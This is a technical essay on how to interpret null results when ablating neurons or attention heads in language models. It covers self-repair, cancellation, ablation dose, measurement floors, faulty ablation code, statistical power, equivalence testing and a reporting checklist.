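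Qin and colleagues masked the units cumulatively, so their curves don't establish their conclusion that the units work as a group and that masking any one has little effect. If perplexity is normal after two units are masked and collapses after the third, the third might have caused the collapse by itself. The search also stopped as soon as perplexity crossed the threshold, so the last unit added was always one that pushed it over. Masking each unit alone, then all but one unit, leaving out each in turn, would show whether the collapse requires the whole set.

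It is also unclear what these units are. The reported proportions imply about 226 million "neurons" in Llama 3 8B, which has only about 459,000 MLP neurons in the sense used here. The damage also goes beyond the loss of one function. A model that guessed evenly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 128,000, so a model with a perplexity of 3.86 million is confidently predicting the wrong tokens. The study is a good reason not to infer that a set is unimportant from the effect of removing its first few members, but we can learn little about any particular function from such a general collapse.

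### Self-repair

A component can also appear unimportant because later components compensate for its removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this during factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated an attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each remaining layer contributed to the logit of the original top token. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the top token's logit, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

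Earlier researchers suggested that dropout causes models to learn such backups. The developers trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to individual attention heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the original contribution, so that ablating a useful head improved the prediction.

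Some of this repair happens without a backup component. Removing a head's output often reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges the remaining logits. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head enlarges the remaining logits by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02, or about 14.8, so it falls by about 0.2 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but caution that the figure is only a rough guide.

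They suggest holding the normalisation fixed during ablation to avoid this problem. For an entropy neuron, doing so would produce a false null, because the neuron affects the output mainly through the normalisation.

Self-repair is a poor explanation for a null result in the last MLP layer, because only the final normalisation can respond to the ablation. It is more plausible for neurons in earlier layers, where researchers can check it by measuring whether later components changed. If neither the later components nor the output changed, no later component hid an effect.

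### Cancellation or replacement

Two different arrangements can produce the same null result. In the first, a neuron adds 2 to a logit and a later neuron always subtracts whatever the first one added. In the second, the later neuron adds 2 only when the first neuron is missing. Ablating the first neuron leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but that neuron made no net contribution to the logit in the first case and normally supplied the whole 2 in the second.

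Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair is usually cancellation. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether short statements were true or false, using pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried 53–57% of the difference between the logits for "true" and "false". The researchers gradually varied these neurons' activations and measured how much other units contributed to the answer.

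The other units' contributions changed roughly linearly with the core neurons' signal. If these units were emergency backups, their contributions should have stayed flat until the signal was gone, then risen. Of 81 later units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the core neurons' signal. Lines fitted at three activation levels also predicted the contributions at levels in between.

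This is good evidence that cancellation can look like self-repair, but it comes from only one task and one token position. The researchers chose the later units because their output weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth, so the proportion that opposed the core neurons may not be typical.

### How much an ablation removes

An ablation can fail to remove the signal that researchers want to test. Ahmad and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call the dose. Let *a* be a neuron's activation on one prompt and *a′* its activation on the matching prompt of the opposite kind. If an ablation sets the neuron to *v*, the dose is

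λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

where *m* is the midpoint between *a* and *a′*. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the other prompt.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.0 on an ambiguous question and 2.5 on the clear version, and its average over the dataset is 2.8. Mean ablation on the ambiguous question leaves 60% of the original difference, so a null result would be weak evidence that the neuron's response to ambiguity doesn't matter. Zero ablation puts the activation below its value on the clear version by five times the original difference, so any effect could come from an activation that the model rarely or never produces. Replacing 3.0 with 2.5 on the ambiguous question is a better test of whether the neuron's response to ambiguity matters.

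The dose also varies between pairs of prompts, even when the replacement value is the same. If two prompts produce nearly the same activation, the dose's denominator is small and an ordinary replacement can give an extreme dose. Researchers should therefore report the distribution of doses as well as the replacement value.

### Floors, ceilings and the wrong measure

A rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Near either limit, even a large change in the model's probabilities can leave the rate almost unchanged, as the log-odds example with hedging rates of 99% and 60% showed.

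*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* gives an example of each extreme in GPT-2 Small. The model's accuracy was 0.0% on simple addition and 99.5% on copying a word from earlier in the text. No ablation could lower its accuracy on addition, but the log-probability of the correct answer, which averaged −7.44, could still fall.

On the copying task, the average log-probability was −0.83, or a typical probability of about 44% for the correct word. Ablating one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with only 0.029 for random heads. The larger drop would reduce the typical probability to about 29%. The correct word can still be the model's top choice at 29%, so accuracy might not change at all.

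Some measures can miss an effect even in the middle of their range. An ideal entropy neuron rescales every logit without changing their order. It should therefore have no effect on top-token accuracy or on reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct token comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. Stolfo and colleagues plotted the change in entropy from neuron 11.2378 alongside the correct token's reciprocal rank, which lets readers distinguish a change in confidence from a change in the order of the tokens. A null result on accuracy is consistent with their account of the neuron, but a precise null on entropy would contradict it.

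Averaging can hide effects too, because increases on some tokens can cancel decreases on others. Researchers can check for this by averaging the absolute changes or by reporting results separately for confident and uncertain predictions.

### Ablating the wrong thing

The same GPT-2 study compared two ways to ablate an attention head in code. Each attention layer has 12 heads. The model joins their outputs into one vector, multiplies it by a matrix that mixes them, and adds the result to the residual stream. The correct code zeroes one head's part of the vector before the mixing. The faulty code zeroes a part of the same size after the mixing, which removes some of every head's contribution and leaves most of the intended head's output in place.

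The two versions gave almost unrelated results. Across all 144 heads, their estimated effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their five most important heads did not overlap. In the smaller DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001, and the top five again did not overlap. The faulty version came from existing research code, so this is a realistic mistake. A null result from it would be almost no evidence about the head being tested.

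The equivalent mistake for an MLP neuron would be to zero an entry of the MLP's output vector instead of an entry in its hidden layer. To guard against such errors, the study's code includes tests that confirm that the intervention changes only the intended values and that removing it restores the original output exactly.

Even when the code is correct, an intervention can have no effect because the information takes another route. Kumaran and colleagues stopped the colon before the confidence rating from attending to the line break after the answer. This changed the scores with their shorter prompt but not with their longer one, which put more than a hundred tokens between the two positions. With the longer prompt, the information probably reached the colon through the tokens in between.

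Their null result for the model's state just before the answer is more convincing because the same interventions at the line break had substantial effects on the same questions. The line break served as a positive control, a case where the method should work and does. A positive control doesn't rule out backup mechanisms at the position being tested, but it makes a coding error or a saturated measure much less likely.

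### How precise the test was

Suppose researchers give a model 100 prompts with a neuron intact and 100 different prompts with it ablated, and the model hedges about half the time in each group. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.071

so the 95% confidence interval extends about 14 percentage points either side of the estimate. An observed difference of zero would be compatible with the ablation having lowered hedging by 10 points. If the true effect were 5 points, the experiment would have only about an 11% chance of detecting it. This chance is the test's statistical power.

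For 80% power, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 prompts

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power. Halving the effect to 2.5 points would quadruple the number.

Researchers can usually use far fewer prompts if they run each one with and without the ablation, because differences between prompts then cancel out. Suppose ablation stops the model from hedging on 7% of prompts and makes it start hedging on 2%, a net fall of 5 percentage points. About 280 prompts, each run twice, would give 80% power to detect this fall. Measuring the difference between the logits of the hedging and answering tokens can reduce the number of prompts further. If ablation lowers this difference by 0.2 on average and the change has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, about 50 prompts give the same power.

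These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Two hundred questions built from the same template with different names may behave more like a handful of independent prompts, and the real uncertainty would then be greater than the calculated value.

### Testing for a negligible effect

A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that the effect is small. An equivalence test can show that. Researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter, then conclude that the real effect is negligible only if the whole confidence interval is closer to zero than that. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction, which is the same as checking a 90% confidence interval.

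With a smallest effect of interest of 5 percentage points, the results might be:

| Estimated change in hedging | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −1 point | −13 to +11 | The test is too imprecise to decide |
| −1 point | −3 to +1 | Any effect is too small to matter |
| −3 points | −4 to −2 | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter |
| −8 points | −10 to −6 | The effect is large enough to matter |

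Neither of the first two results would be significant in an ordinary test, but only the second is evidence against the neuron's claimed role. The experiment with 100 prompts per group could never show that an effect is below 5 points, because its 90% interval extends nearly 12 points on either side of the estimate. If the true effect were zero, researchers would need about 1,710 prompts per group for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 5 points. If they ran the same prompts with and without ablation, they would need only about 140 prompts, assuming ablation made the model start hedging on 2% of them and stop hedging on another 2%.

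The 5-point threshold needs a justification. One option is to compare it with the behaviour the neuron is supposed to explain. If a model hedges on 70% of ambiguous questions and 10% of their clear versions, a 5-point effect is one-twelfth of the 60-point gap. A researcher who claims that the neuron controls hedging should expect a larger effect, while one who claims only that it contributes might need a smaller threshold. Researchers should set the threshold before they see the results so that they can't choose one that gives the answer they prefer.

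### Four kinds of null

Even a precise null result refutes only the claim the experiment tested. The table assumes that the intervention worked and that the interval excludes any effect large enough to matter.

| Null result | Claim it refutes | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating one neuron has no effect | The behaviour depends on this neuron alone | The neuron has duplicates, or activating it changes the behaviour |
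| Ablating the set has no effect | The behaviour depends on this set | Units outside the set can do the same work |
| The set has no more effect than matched controls | The selected neurons matter more than the controls | Both groups contribute to the behaviour |
| The set has equal effects in two categories | The set matters more for one category | The categories depend on different neurons within the set |

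The meaning of a null result against controls depends on what the controls match. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes strict controls for a vision model. They disturb the network at the same place and by the same amount as the ablation, but in a way unrelated to what the ablated block computed. If the ablation has no more effect than these controls, its effect may come only from the size of the disturbance.

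The comparison itself also needs to be precise enough to interpret. Suppressing H-neurons lowered accuracy by about one point more than suppressing random neurons, but the experiment was too small to show whether that difference was real or negligible.

The last null in the table is the easiest to misread. Suppose ablating 20 neurons reduces hedging equally on ambiguous questions and questions with missing information. The 20 might form one shared mechanism, or they might include separate neurons for each category, as a whole layer might. Effects can also be equal because the ablation damages the model in general, or because it has no effect in either category.

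Exchanging activations would give stronger evidence for a shared mechanism. While the model reads an ambiguous question, researchers could replace the 20 neurons' activations with those from a missing-information question. If the neurons carry the same signal in both cases, the model should hedge about as often as before. Using activations from a clear question instead should reduce hedging. Both results would be needed, because the first alone could mean that the neurons don't affect hedging.

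Failing to find specificity isn't evidence of equal importance. In the GPT-2 study, a test of whether the top five heads mattered more for copying than for addition gave p = 0.078, then p = 0.274 in a larger rerun. The same test gave p = 0.001 in DistilGPT2. The GPT-2 result is a good reason not to call its heads specific to copying, but without an equivalence test it doesn't show that they matter equally for both tasks.

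### When a null should retire a name

Researchers can explain away almost any null result by proposing an undiscovered backup. To keep the neuron's label open to refutation, anyone who proposes a backup should make a testable prediction, such as which components will change after the ablation or which joint ablation will reveal the effect. Ahmad and colleagues show that researchers can partly make such predictions in advance from the weights. Across 81 units, the more closely a core neuron's output weights aligned with another unit's input weights, the more strongly that unit tended to respond to the neuron (rank correlation 0.73).

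Researchers should drop a causal name such as "hedging neuron" if a precise test with a working positive control shows a negligible effect on hedging under the conditions the name covers, and ablating the likely backups as well doesn't reveal an effect. The result should also hold on a second set of prompts. If activating the neuron still changes hedging, researchers may report that the neuron can affect hedging, but not that the model normally uses it that way.

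The same null result would not refute a name that describes only a correlation. A neuron whose activity predicts hedging on new questions remains a useful detector even if ablating it has no effect. A null result can also be a reason to narrow a neuron's name rather than drop it, as when a "confidence neuron" turns out to affect only hedging.

### A checklist for reporting a null

- State the exact claim under test, including the kinds of text and the behaviour it covers.
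- Say whether the null concerns one neuron, a set, a comparison with controls or a comparison between categories.
- Give the smallest effect that would matter, the reason for choosing it and whether the choice came before the results.
- Report the estimated effect with its confidence interval and the number of independent prompts.
- Give the replacement value and show how far it moved the neuron's activation on the test prompts.
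- Confirm that the code changed the intended unit and nothing else.
- Report the rate of the behaviour before ablation, along with a continuous measure such as a logit difference.
- Include a positive control that uses the same intervention, measure and prompts.
- Report whether later components changed, and what happened when likely duplicates or backups were ablated too.
- Compare the result with matched controls, and give an interval for the difference.
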